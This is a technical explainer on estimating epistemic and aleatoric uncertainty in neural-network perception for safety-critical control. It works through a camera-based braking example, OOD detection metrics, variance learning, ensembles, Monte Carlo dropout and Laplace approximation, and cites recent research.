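# Epistemic uncertainty in perception for safety-critical control, and why out-of-distribution detection is hard

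## What a controller needs to know about its perception system

A perception system turns sensor data from a robot, vehicle or aircraft, such as camera images or laser scans, into an estimate of the state of its surroundings, including where the road runs and how far away the next obstacle is. A controller uses that estimate to choose an action, such as how hard to brake. The action changes the situation, the sensors record the change, and the loop repeats several times a second. Control is safety-critical when a wrong action can injure people or wreck the machine.

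Deep neural networks now underpin the best perception methods (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). Such a network returns an answer for any image, including images unlike any in its training set. Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and a controller can allow for it only if the perception system reports it. Reporting it reliably has proved hard, in large part because it is hard to recognise unfamiliar inputs, a task known as out-of-distribution detection.

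### A vehicle with one camera

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe two ways of arranging the control loop. A delivery drone might have separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and low-level control. A household robot arm might instead use one network to turn camera images into movements, with no explicit state estimate for an engineer to check. The modular arrangement is easier to reason about because the perception error appears in an explicit state estimate. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, write this estimate as x̂ = x + e(x), where x is the true state and e is an unknown error. The controller receives x̂ but not x or e.

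Take a vehicle with a single forward camera that delivers 10 images a second. A network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle in the lane, and the controller uses this estimate to decide when to brake. The brakes take half a second to act and then slow the vehicle at 6 m/s², so the vehicle needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. At 18 m/s, about 65 km/h, this is 9 + 27 = 36 m. The controller adds a 4 m margin, so it brakes when the estimated distance falls to 40 m.

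Now suppose the camera reports 40 m but the obstacle is at 25 m. The controller brakes at once, which is the right response at 40 m, so it has no fault that an engineer could repair. The vehicle covers 9 m before the brakes act, has 16 m left, and hits the obstacle at √(18² − 2·6·16) ≈ 11.5 m/s, or 41 km/h.

If the estimate was too long by the same factor of 1.6 all along, the camera had already reported 64 m when the obstacle was 40 m away, and about eight more images went by before the reported distance fell to 40 m. Averaging the estimates from those images would not have corrected the error, because averaging removes only errors that differ from one image to the next. If the system had reported a range of 40 to 64 m when the obstacle was 40 m away, a controller acting on the near end would have braked then and stopped with its 4 m to spare.

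More elaborate controllers fail in the same way. Yun and Azizan simulated a small racing car with a standard safety filter, a component that changes a planned action as little as needed to keep the system in a safe set. The filter relied on estimates of an obstacle's distance and bearing from a network trained on round obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m. None of 1,000 runs with round obstacles ended in a collision, but with squares, triangles and stars 1.5 to 2 m across, the car collided in 18% of runs and got stuck in another 18.4%. For a simulated four-legged robot with a camera, going from a sphere in a high-contrast scene to a cube in imitation fog raised the collision rate from 2% to 97% over 100 trials. The 97% figure doesn't predict how often a real robot would collide, because the experimenters deliberately steered the robot at the obstacle and changed the object and the lighting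 together. Still, the filter applied the same rule in every run, and that rule assumes the state estimate is correct.

### How 25 m becomes 40 m

A single image is not enough to determine distance, because scenes of different scale can produce identical images. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) therefore call the problem ill-posed in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*. A network has to rely on regularities from its training data, and the two that matter most on a road concern an object's size and its position on the ground. If an object of true height H appears h pixels tall to a camera with a focal length of f pixels, its distance is Z = fH/h. If the object stands on flat ground and its base appears y pixels below the centre of the image from a level camera Y metres above the road, then Z = fY/y.

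van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which of these cues a network called MonoDepth used. They pasted cars into street scenes and varied size and position separately. When only the position changed, the reported distance followed it, with some overestimation. When only the size changed, the reported distance did not move at all. They also pasted in a fridge and a dog, neither of which occurs in the training images, and in the depth map both disappeared into flat road.

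A network can report an obstacle at 25 m as 40 m away if it mistakes part of the obstacle for road. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road. Its line of sight to a point 0.56 m up the front of the obstacle would meet the road at 40 m if the obstacle were not there, so the network reports 40 m for those pixels.

The same error can also arise in an ordinary scene. From a camera 1.5 m above the road, the bottom of a car is 3.4° below the horizontal at 25 m and 2.1° below it at 40 m. If the vehicle carrying the camera pitches down by 1.3° and nothing corrects for it, a car at 25 m appears where a car at 40 m should. MonoDepth only partly corrected for pitch. When van Dijk and de Croon shifted the image crop to imitate a pitch of 2 to 3°, the horizon in the depth map moved by about 0.7 of the true shift. For methods that depend wholly on the road plane, *Typography-Based Monocular Distance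 Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) puts the error from 2° of pitch at more than 10% at typical following distances. By the geometry above, the error at 25 m is much larger. Other methods estimate distance from a vehicle's apparent size, but vehicle widths vary by tens of percent, and according to *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026), any error in the assumed width causes a proportional error in the distance. If such a method assumes that a vehicle 1.1 m wide is 1.8 m wide, it will place the vehicle at about 40 m when it is at 25 m.

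The MonoDepth experiments tested one older network on one dataset. Liu and colleagues describe newer foundation models for depth that are trained on tens of millions of images and cope far better with scenes outside their training sets, so it would be rash to assume that a current model would miss a fridge. Unfamiliar objects are still a concern, however. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026), which concerns labelling road scenes pixel by pixel, starts from the premise that such objects can lead to overconfident and potentially dangerous predictions. A low average error can also hide large individual errors. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) cites relative errors of 5–6% for several depth networks on KITTI, a standard collection of driving images, and adds that such networks often degrade sharply in novel scenes. At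 25 m, a 6% error is 1.5 m, but a network with that average could still make rare errors of 15 m.

### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. For example, rain on the lens can blur the edge where an obstacle meets the road, so the image no longer shows whether the obstacle is 25 m or 30 m away. More training data does not remove this uncertainty, but clearing the lens might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. An image of an object that never appeared in training may be sharp and contain all the necessary information, but the model has not learned to use it. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) makes the same distinction between information missing from the input and what the model does not know.

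A controller may well get a better distance from ten images than from one when raindrops cause the error, because the drops move between images. Taking more images of the fridge doesn't help, because each one gives the same wrong distance.

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) express both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as variances. They argue that with large datasets, aleatoric uncertainty deserves most of the attention because abundant data remove most of the epistemic uncertainty. This is plausible for scenes like those in the data, but they add that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify examples from outside the data. The paper opens with an example of the possible consequences. In May 2016, a driver-assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and a person died. They suggest that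 the system might have made a better decision if it had reported high uncertainty.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can overlap. If the training data includes no images taken in the rain, an image smeared by rain is both noisy and unlike the training data, so both uncertainties should rise.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Here, "distribution" means the process that produced the images, including how often it produces each kind. Sinha and colleagues concede that OOD has no generally agreed, precise definition. An example from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows why. Brightening small photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4 reduced a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%,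 55.2% and 37.9%, respectively. Someone has to choose how much brightening makes a photograph OOD.

Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, a car 25 m away is still 25 m away in fog or at night. Semantic shift is the appearance of a kind of object that the model has no category for. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, so a horse in fog is a shift along both for a system trained on neither horses nor fog. Usage varies, so readers have to check what an author means. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), for instance, uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, which Sinha and colleagues call concept shift.

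It is a separate question whether a system is inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed and permitted to operate. Dario and colleagues specified this domain for a runway detector and checked an existing training set of 12,212 images against its limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. Only 64% of the images met those limits.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

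The controller needs to know whether the distance estimate is wrong, but no component can report that directly without the true distance. Engineers therefore monitor unfamiliarity or uncertainty instead, but error, unfamiliarity and uncertainty can each occur without the other two.

An input can be unfamiliar without making the distance estimate uncertain or wrong. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted plain black triangles, which exist on no road, into their street scenes, and MonoDepth detected them and placed them, apparently by their lowest point. A distance system could correctly report such an object at 25 m with a narrow range. (A classifier could not be right about an object outside its categories, because it would have no correct label for it.) An estimate can also be uncertain even though the input is familiar and the estimate is right. Kendall and Gal expect very high uncertainty from a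 featureless wall, but the training set may contain thousands of such walls, and the system may still correctly estimate 25 m. Finally, an estimate can be wrong even though the input is familiar and the range is narrow, as when the nose dips and the system places an ordinary car at 40 m on a clear day. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related danger for aircraft, where an image can look valid and yield a confident output although the features on which the prediction depends are absent.

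A program computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score from an input, and a higher score means the input is less familiar. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program classifies the input as unfamiliar. Ten invented images, each with an obstacle at 25 m, illustrate how such scores work.

| Image | Group | OOD score | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, dry road | ID | 0.10 | 25 m |
| Truck, nose of own vehicle dipped | ID | 0.15 | 40 m |
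| Pedestrian | ID | 0.20 | 24 m |
| Cyclist | ID | 0.30 | 26 m |
| Car against low sun | ID | 0.60 | 27 m |
| Mattress | OOD | 0.45 | 40 m |
| Car in fog | OOD | 0.55 | 26 m |
| Overturned caravan | OOD | 0.70 | 38 m |
| Horse | OOD | 0.80 | 25 m |
| Fallen tree | OOD | 0.90 | 24 m |

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random ID input, so random guessing gives 0.5. With five images in each group, there are 25 pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The mattress and the fog each score higher than four of the five ID images, and the caravan, the horse and the tree each score higher than all five, so the AUROC is 23/25 = 0.92.

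FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, the threshold has to accept all of them, and a single image taken against low sun raises it to 0.60. The mattress and the fog score below that, so two of the five OOD images are accepted and FPR@95 is 40%, even though the AUROC of 0.92 looks respectable. If the low-sun image had scored 0.40, AUROC would be 1 and FPR@95 would be 0%.

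Even that perfect detector would accept the truck, with its wrong estimate of 40 m, and reject the fog, the horse and the tree, whose distance estimates were fine. Guérin and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They used the known labels to simulate a detector that separates in-distribution from OOD images perfectly, and counted how many of a classifier's errors it caught. In most of their 18 tests with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the errors, and it did worse with covariate shift. The exact share depends on how many novel images a test includes, and these were small photographs, not road scenes. But in any setting, a perfect OOD detector accepts every error on a familiar input, because it rejects only OOD inputs.

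Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues the same. A distance estimate counts as wrong only if its error exceeds some tolerance. Here the tolerance comes from the controller, because at 18 m/s an estimate that is 4 m too long uses up the whole reserve.

### The order of the work

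Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot must always choose some action, even while a monitor signals that its perception is unreliable, so the vehicle needs more than an alarm. Its builder first estimates how uncertain each distance is, then detects the images for which that estimate is also unreliable. The builder next uses these results to set an error bound, a limit on how far the reported distance can be from the true one, so that the controller can act on the shortest distance in that range. When the range is too wide to drive on, a fallback takes over. This is a prepared action such as a stop, which itself needs 36 m of road at 18 m/s. Testing comes last and has to cover the whole control loop, because the effect of a perception error depends on what the vehicle is doing. At 5 m/s the vehicle stops within 4.6 m and keeps 4 m in reserve, so an estimate 60% too long does no harm, but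 at 18 m/s the same error leads to a crash.

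## Separating sensor noise from model ignorance

Averaging several distance estimates reduces the noise, but a controller can rely on the average only if it has a measure of how noisy the estimates were. The noise varies with the scene. Estimates for a car may scatter by half a metre from one image to the next in dry daylight and by several metres in heavy rain. The usual solution is a network that outputs a variance with every distance.

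### Learning the noise from errors

For an image x, the network outputs a mean μ(x), which serves as the distance estimate, and a variance σ²(x). Training assumes that the true distance y follows a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance, and adjusts the network to make the true distances in the training data as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the average, over all training images, of

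½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

The network learns the variance without uncertainty labels. A larger variance reduces the second term of the loss, which penalizes errors, but increases the first. For a group of images that the network cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error in the group. If errors in heavy rain are typically 3 m, the variance for those images settles near 9 m². In Kendall and Gal's depth experiments, the learned variance was high for distant points, reflective surfaces and edges where one object hides another, all of which often make depth hard to estimate from a single camera. Predicting the variance adds almost no computing time.

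A filter then combines the distance estimates from the images. If the obstacle stands still and the vehicle measures its own motion, the filter can convert each earlier estimate into a distance from the present position. It weights each estimate by 1/σ², so a rain-smeared image has less influence than a clear one. If n images are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is σ/√n. Ten images, which take a second to collect, reduce a standard deviation of 3 m to 0.95 m.

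This calculation depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the error in image i is b + εᵢ, where b is the same in every image and the εᵢ are independent noise with variance σ². The mean squared error of the average is then b² + σ²/n, and more images shrink only the second term. The filter accounts only for σ, so even if b is 15 m, its reported standard deviation after ten images is 0.95 m. Each further image lowers that figure without reducing b.

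An error proportional to distance also distorts the measured closing speed. If the camera reports 1.6 times the true distance to a parked car, then for a vehicle driving at 18 m/s the measured gap closes at 28.8 m/s. A filter that assumes a stationary obstacle could flag the mismatch. In traffic, however, the filter must also estimate the obstacle's speed, and a car approaching at 10.8 m/s would produce exactly the same readings.

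Images can also share noise. Glare from a low sun or a smear on the lens distorts many images in a row in much the same way. If the errors in any two images have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.5, averaging ten images reduces a standard deviation of 3 m to only 2.2 m, and more images can't reduce it below 2.1 m.

### How far noise estimation is solved

The standard way of training a network to estimate aleatoric uncertainty can fail even on a very easy task, although engineers often treat this kind of uncertainty as the solved half of the problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network to learn the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) from points with a noise of only 0.01. With squared error, the network learned the curve in 100,000 updates. With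 the standard Gaussian loss, it still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates and predicted a large variance there. Changing the optimiser or the architecture did not help.

This happens because, under the Gaussian loss, each example pulls on the predicted mean with a strength equal to its error divided by its predicted variance. Suppose a network is 1 m out on a car and 15 m out on an overturned caravan, and its variances match these errors at 1 and 225 m². The car pulls with a strength of 1 and the caravan with 15/225, or 1/15, whereas under the squared error the caravan would pull 15 times as hard as the car. The network keeps improving on cars but improves little on caravans, and its ignorance of them appears as noise in the predicted variance. In a dataset on the motion of sliding objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the examples the network had fitted poorly for this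 reason were the most important ones to model correctly.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), treating that factor as a constant when computing gradients. At β = 0 this is the original loss, and at β = 1 the mean is trained as it would be under squared error. They generally got the best results with β = 0.5, at which the car and the caravan in the example above would influence the mean equally.

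Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, describe the opposite failure. A large network can fit every distance in its training data exactly, including the noise. As the training errors go to zero, so do the predicted variances, and the network then predicts almost no error on new images. Setting the variances on held-out data, which played no part in fitting the mean, prevents this. When this was done and training ran long enough for the mean to settle, many existing methods did well across several kinds of data. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the optimisation trouble that Seitzer and colleagues describe, so it evidently does not affect every network.

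Jordahn and colleagues also propose a method that requires little computation. They leave a trained network unchanged and fit a linear variance output on held-out data, using the network's intermediate layers as inputs. The last layer alone may not be enough, because training for the mean can discard information needed to predict the variance. For instance, the distance to a car does not depend on whether the lens is wet, so the last layer may retain no information about the water, even though water makes the estimate noisy.

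Noise estimation therefore works well if there is enough labelled data to hold some back, if the noise on the road is like the noise in the data, and if the mean is unbiased. The learned variance gives little warning when the second condition fails. Kendall and Gal trained a network on outdoor scenes and tested it on indoor ones. The average aleatoric variance barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.46, while the epistemic variance rose from 2.8 to 4.9. Because σ² is a prediction based on past errors, a vehicle's camera may get the same σ² as before even if its sensor is failing or there is an unfamiliar kind of rain on its lens.

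A biased mean causes a subtler problem. According to Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, the expected value of the learned variance is

(f(x) − μ(x))² + σ²(x),

where f(x) is the correct mean and σ²(x) now stands for the true noise. The squared bias goes into the "noise". *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) derives a similar result for networks in physics, whose learned variance absorbs both the noise in the data and the network's own residual error.

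Suppose the data contain caravans that the network consistently places 15 m too far away, with 1 m of true noise. The learned standard deviation is √226, or about 15 m, which is a reasonable measure of the error on a single image. But the filter treats the errors as independent between images, so after ten images its standard deviation falls to 4.8 m, even though the distance estimate is still 15 m too long.

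### Splitting the total in two

A single network with a variance output offers no separate measure of its ignorance. One way to get such a measure is to collect several networks that all fit the training data, for example by training the same design from different random starting points. They should agree where the data determine the answer, and may differ elsewhere. If member k of this group reports a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ², the variance of the combined prediction is

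total variance = average of the σₖ² + variance of the μₖ.

In an ensemble, the average of the members' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. If three members place a car at 24, 25 and 26 m, each with a standard deviation of 2 m, the aleatoric part is 4 m² and the epistemic part is 0.7 m², for a total variance of 4.7 m². If they place a caravan at 25, 33 and 41 m with the same standard deviations, the aleatoric part is still 4 m², but the epistemic part is 42.7 m² and the overall standard deviation is 6.8 m.

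For a classifier, entropy takes the place of variance. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. The corresponding formula is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information.

The average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, also called the expected entropy, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information measures how far the members disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty. Both can be computed, for example, for a classifier that decides whether an image patch shows clear road or an obstacle.

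| Members' probability of clear road | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| One 99%, the other 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.92 bit |
| Both 99%, but the patch shows an unknown object | 0.08 bit | 0.08 bit | 0 |

When both members give 50%, their predictions agree that the image is ambiguous. Rain over the patch could cause this, and another image might resolve it. When one member gives 99% and the other 1%, both predictions are nearly certain, but they conflict. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, so a controller that receives only the total cannot distinguish this conflict from ambiguity caused by rain.

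The bottom row is the dangerous case. Both members mistake the unknown object for road and give exactly the outputs they would give for empty road, so any quantity computed from those outputs is the same in both situations. The variance formula has the same weakness, since three members that all place the caravan at 40 m have zero epistemic variance.

### When bias passes for noise

Agreement between members is a poor sign of knowledge because it covers only some of the ways in which a model can be ignorant. Jiménez and colleagues list five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

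- Approximation error: even the best model of the chosen type cannot represent the truth, as when a straight line has to follow a curve.
- Estimation bias: training on limited data, with the usual measures against overfitting, leads on average to a model that is systematically off.
- Data uncertainty: a different sample of training images would have produced a different model.
- Procedural uncertainty: different random starting weights, or a different order of the images, would also have done so.
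- Distributional uncertainty: the inputs in use are out-of-distribution.

Training several networks on the same data varies only the procedure. A systematic error common to all of them adds nothing to their disagreement.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this on a synthetic problem with a known answer. The target is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) for x between 0 and 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of x². Below x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full cycles with almost no noise, so it is hard to learn but can be learned fully. Above 0.4, it covers less than a fifth of a cycle and the noise is large. A sound method should therefore classify the uncertainty as mostly epistemic below 0.4 and mostly aleatoric above it.

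They trained ten networks on the same points and got the reverse on the left. The networks smoothed over the rapid oscillations, and the resulting errors appeared as noise in the variance outputs. Because all ten smoothed in much the same way, the epistemic estimate stayed low. With 100 training points, the average bias over the whole range was 0.147, but the epistemic variance was 0.007, a standard deviation of only 0.084. With 500 points, the bias fell to 0.100 and the epistemic standard deviation to 0.063, so the bias was still the larger of the two.

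To see how much variation the ten networks had missed, the researchers drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each. The spread of these 200 networks included both data and procedural uncertainty, and it was clearly larger than the spread of the original ten. The same problems appeared when they predicted the duration of 1.2 million New York taxi rides, although the "true" noise there was an estimate from networks trained on the full dataset.

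Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking the bias separately on held-out data, combining several methods, and treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on the true value. But their own results show that an estimate can also be far too high, and a vehicle that acted on one would brake unnecessarily. On the 100-point problem, two approximate Bayesian methods reported epistemic variances of 2.1 and 4.2, against 0.04 for the 200 networks. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the underlying function.

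### Whether the two can be separated at all

These failures could mean that the estimators are bad, or that the two kinds of uncertainty can't be cleanly separated. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the entropy formula on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each of 12 methods, they ranked the photographs by aleatoric estimate and by epistemic estimate and compared the rankings. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99, so photographs that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Similarly, Kendall and Gal found in 2017 that networks estimating only aleatoric uncertainty ranked pixels in nearly the same order as networks estimating only epistemic uncertainty.

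Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet and the networks have learned them less well. Mucsányi and colleagues put the unavoidable part at 0.45 at most and attribute the rest to the formulas. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a classifier's ordinary confidence and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis estimates were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about a photograph. This result is encouraging but narrow, because the method had been tuned on the same kinds and strength of image corruption that the test used, and its advantage in detecting corrupted images disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger.

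Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents*, go further and conclude that nobody can split the two exactly. The high correlations are part of their evidence, though the pair at 0.15 weakens it. Their stronger argument is that researchers disagree about what the terms mean. Suppose a learner has concluded that the probability of an obstacle is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 but does not know which, a sharper version of the 99%-against-1% case. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models still plausible, it is close to its minimum, since only two are left. If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on how many similar images the training set contained. The 0.92 bit in the table above uses the first definition.

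Bias causes a similar dispute. No amount of data makes a straight line fit a curve, so some researchers count the remaining error as aleatoric. Others count it as epistemic, because a more flexible model would remove it. The choice matters in practice because an engineer who treats the error as noise has no reason to look for a better model. The definition of epistemic uncertainty as anything that more data or a better model could reduce includes bias, and Jiménez and colleagues also classify bias as epistemic.

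Kirchhof and colleagues also draw on the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009 that modellers choose whether to label an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic, and use the label to show others which uncertainties they intend to reduce. For example, the uncertainty from rain on the lens is irreducible for a controller that must act on the present image, but partly reducible for one that can wait 0.1 s for another image, while the vehicle travels 1.8 m at 18 m/s. Ignorance also affects the noise estimate, because a network that has never seen a caravan has no basis for judging how noisy its estimates for caravans are.

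*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that these two terms are used for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, or the expected entropy in the formula. The expected entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain, and it can be badly wrong. When one member predicts 99% and the other 1%, it implies that more data would remove all but 0.08 bit of uncertainty. But if half of all patches with that appearance are obstacles and half are road, both members would learn to predict 50% from unlimited data, and a full bit would remain.

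They propose to start from the decision instead, and define uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects even after choosing the best action given its beliefs. This equals the variance if the loss is the squared error of a distance estimate, and the entropy for probabilistic predictions with a logarithmic loss. A braking controller has a different loss. Suppose it believes that an obstacle is at 40 m with a probability of 90% and at 25 m with a probability of 10%. The variance is 20 m², and it would be the same if the alternative to 40 m were 55 m. But at 18 m/s, the vehicle has a 10% chance of crashing under the first belief even if it brakes at once, and no chance under the second.

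This is a good reason not to pass a bare variance to the controller. Unknown objects remain a problem, however, because the expected loss still comes from the model's own beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable guide to whether to trust it, and that someone has to compare its predictions with outside evidence.

### What an engineer can still use

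*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* lists safety requirements among the developments that made it important to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and much of that case holds despite the criticisms. The two still need different remedies, such as a wiper for sensor noise and more training images for model ignorance. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful during training, particularly for choosing which data to collect, provided that authors define them precisely.

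The filter also needs a slightly different distinction, between errors that change from image to image and errors that persist. Persistent errors include most bias and some noise, such as that caused by the smear on the lens. An engineer can measure both kinds without settling the dispute over definitions. The test vehicle carries a laser scanner that supplies the true distance, and the engineer records the camera's error in every image as the vehicle approaches a few hundred different obstacles. Averaging across images reduces the scatter within each approach, but the spread in average error between approaches remains.

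If the scatter is 3 m and the spread is 4 m, the standard deviation after ten images is √(4² + 0.95²), or 4.1 m. A filter that assumed independent noise would report 0.95 m. The engineer can stop the filter from reporting an uncertainty below 4 m, however many images it has averaged. The 4 m figure holds only for the kinds of obstacle and weather in the recordings. If no recorded approach included a caravan, the vehicle still depends on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty when it approaches one.

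## Choosing a method to estimate epistemic uncertainty

All methods estimate a network's epistemic uncertainty indirectly. Some change part of the network, such as its starting weights, and measure how much its distance estimate changes. Others measure how far an image is from the training images, and others train the network to output its uncertainty. The methods differ in how much computation they need, whether an engineer has to retrain the network, and which errors they miss.

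### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The spread of the distances they predict serves as the epistemic uncertainty. Each network is trained separately and processes every image, so five networks require five training runs and five times the computation per image.

Suppose the ensemble members estimate the distance to a parked car as 20.1, 19.8, 20.3, 19.9 and 20.0 m. The mean is 20.0 m and the standard deviation is about 0.2 m. For an overturned caravan, they estimate 14, 22, 31, 18 and 25 m. The mean is 22 m, the deviations from it are −8, 0, 9, −4 and 3 m, and the standard deviation is √(170/5), or about 5.8 m.

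At 10 m/s the vehicle needs 13.3 m to stop, so with its 4 m margin it brakes when an obstacle is 17.3 m away. A controller that uses the caravan's mean distance of 22 m does not brake yet. If it first subtracts one standard deviation, it uses 16.2 m and brakes immediately.

But five members are a small sample. If training produces networks whose estimates have a Gaussian scatter of 2 m, the spread of five members will lie between 0.6 and 3.0 m in 95% of cases. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with 10 members, this sampling noise alone limits the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty to about 0.7. With 128 members the limit is about 0.97, but few teams can afford 128 training runs.

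### When five members agree on a wrong distance

Suppose the vehicle's nose dips by 1.3° again, with a car 25 m ahead. All five members were trained on images from a level camera, where an object's position in the image reliably indicates its distance. They estimate the distance as 39.8, 40.1, 40.3, 39.9 and 40.2 m. The spread is 0.2 m, the same as for the parked car, but every member overestimates the distance by about 15 m.

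The ensemble members agree because they all learned the same shortcut from the training data. Their agreement is evidence that the data and the training procedure determine the answer, but that answer can still be wrong. Adding more members would not reveal the shared error.

One variation, called bagging, trains each ensemble member on a different random part of the data. The spread of their predictions then also reflects uncertainty from the particular sample of images, which Jiménez and colleagues found missing from ordinary ensembles. Bagging doesn't help with the dipped nose, because all the images come from a level camera. Adding a network that estimates distance from apparent size would help, because its estimate would still be about 25 m. But its estimate would also differ from the others' for an unusually narrow vehicle whose distance they had estimated correctly.

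### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, mainly to prevent overfitting. In Monte Carlo dropout, the engineer leaves dropout on after training and passes the same image through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random set of units, and the spread of the results is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This takes only one training run, and a network that already uses dropout needs no retraining.

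The extra computation instead happens while the vehicle is driving. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) used 30 passes per input, and Wizgall and colleagues used 128. If one pass takes 15 ms, 30 passes in sequence take 0.45 s, and a vehicle moving at 18 m/s travels 8.1 m in that time. Parallel hardware can shorten the delay. Applying dropout only in the last few layers also helps, because the earlier layers then run only once per image.

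The typical weakness of dropout is that the spread of its predictions depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. If dropout removes a single unit with input a and weight w with probability p, and otherwise scales its output by 1/(1 − p), the variance of the output is w²a²p/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies this variance by nine, and more data does not reduce it unless w changes. A whole network can adapt its weights during training, and in Fellaji and Pennerath's tests on handwritten digits, the dropout uncertainty did fall with more data. Even so, the spread can't be trusted as an error in metres until it has been checked against measured errors. All passes also use the weights from one training run, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

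### Laplace approximation and SCOD

The Laplace approximation estimates how far a trained network's weights could move before the network fits the training data noticeably worse. The less sharply the training loss curves around those weights, the wider the range of values that would fit the data almost as well.

The cheapest version considers only the last layer. Let φ(x) be the features that the layer receives for image x, and vᵢ the noise variance of training image i. A constant τ states how closely the method assumes the weights to be fixed before any data. The method computes the matrix

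Λ = τI + Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/vᵢ

and reports φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x) as the epistemic variance.

Suppose a network has two features and is trained on 1,000 images, each with a noise variance of 4 m². The first feature is 1 in every training image, and the second is 0. With τ = 0.01, the diagonal entries of Λ are about 250 and 0.01. A new image with features (1, 0) gets a variance of 1/250 m², a standard deviation of 6 cm. An image with features (0, 1) gets 100 m², a standard deviation of 10 m. That 10 m comes entirely from τ, because the training images contain no information about the second feature. Wizgall and colleagues choose τ by how well the model explains the training data, but its value for an unseen feature is still an assumption.

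The last-layer method needs one extra pass over the training data. On the road, it runs the main network once per image and then does a small calculation.

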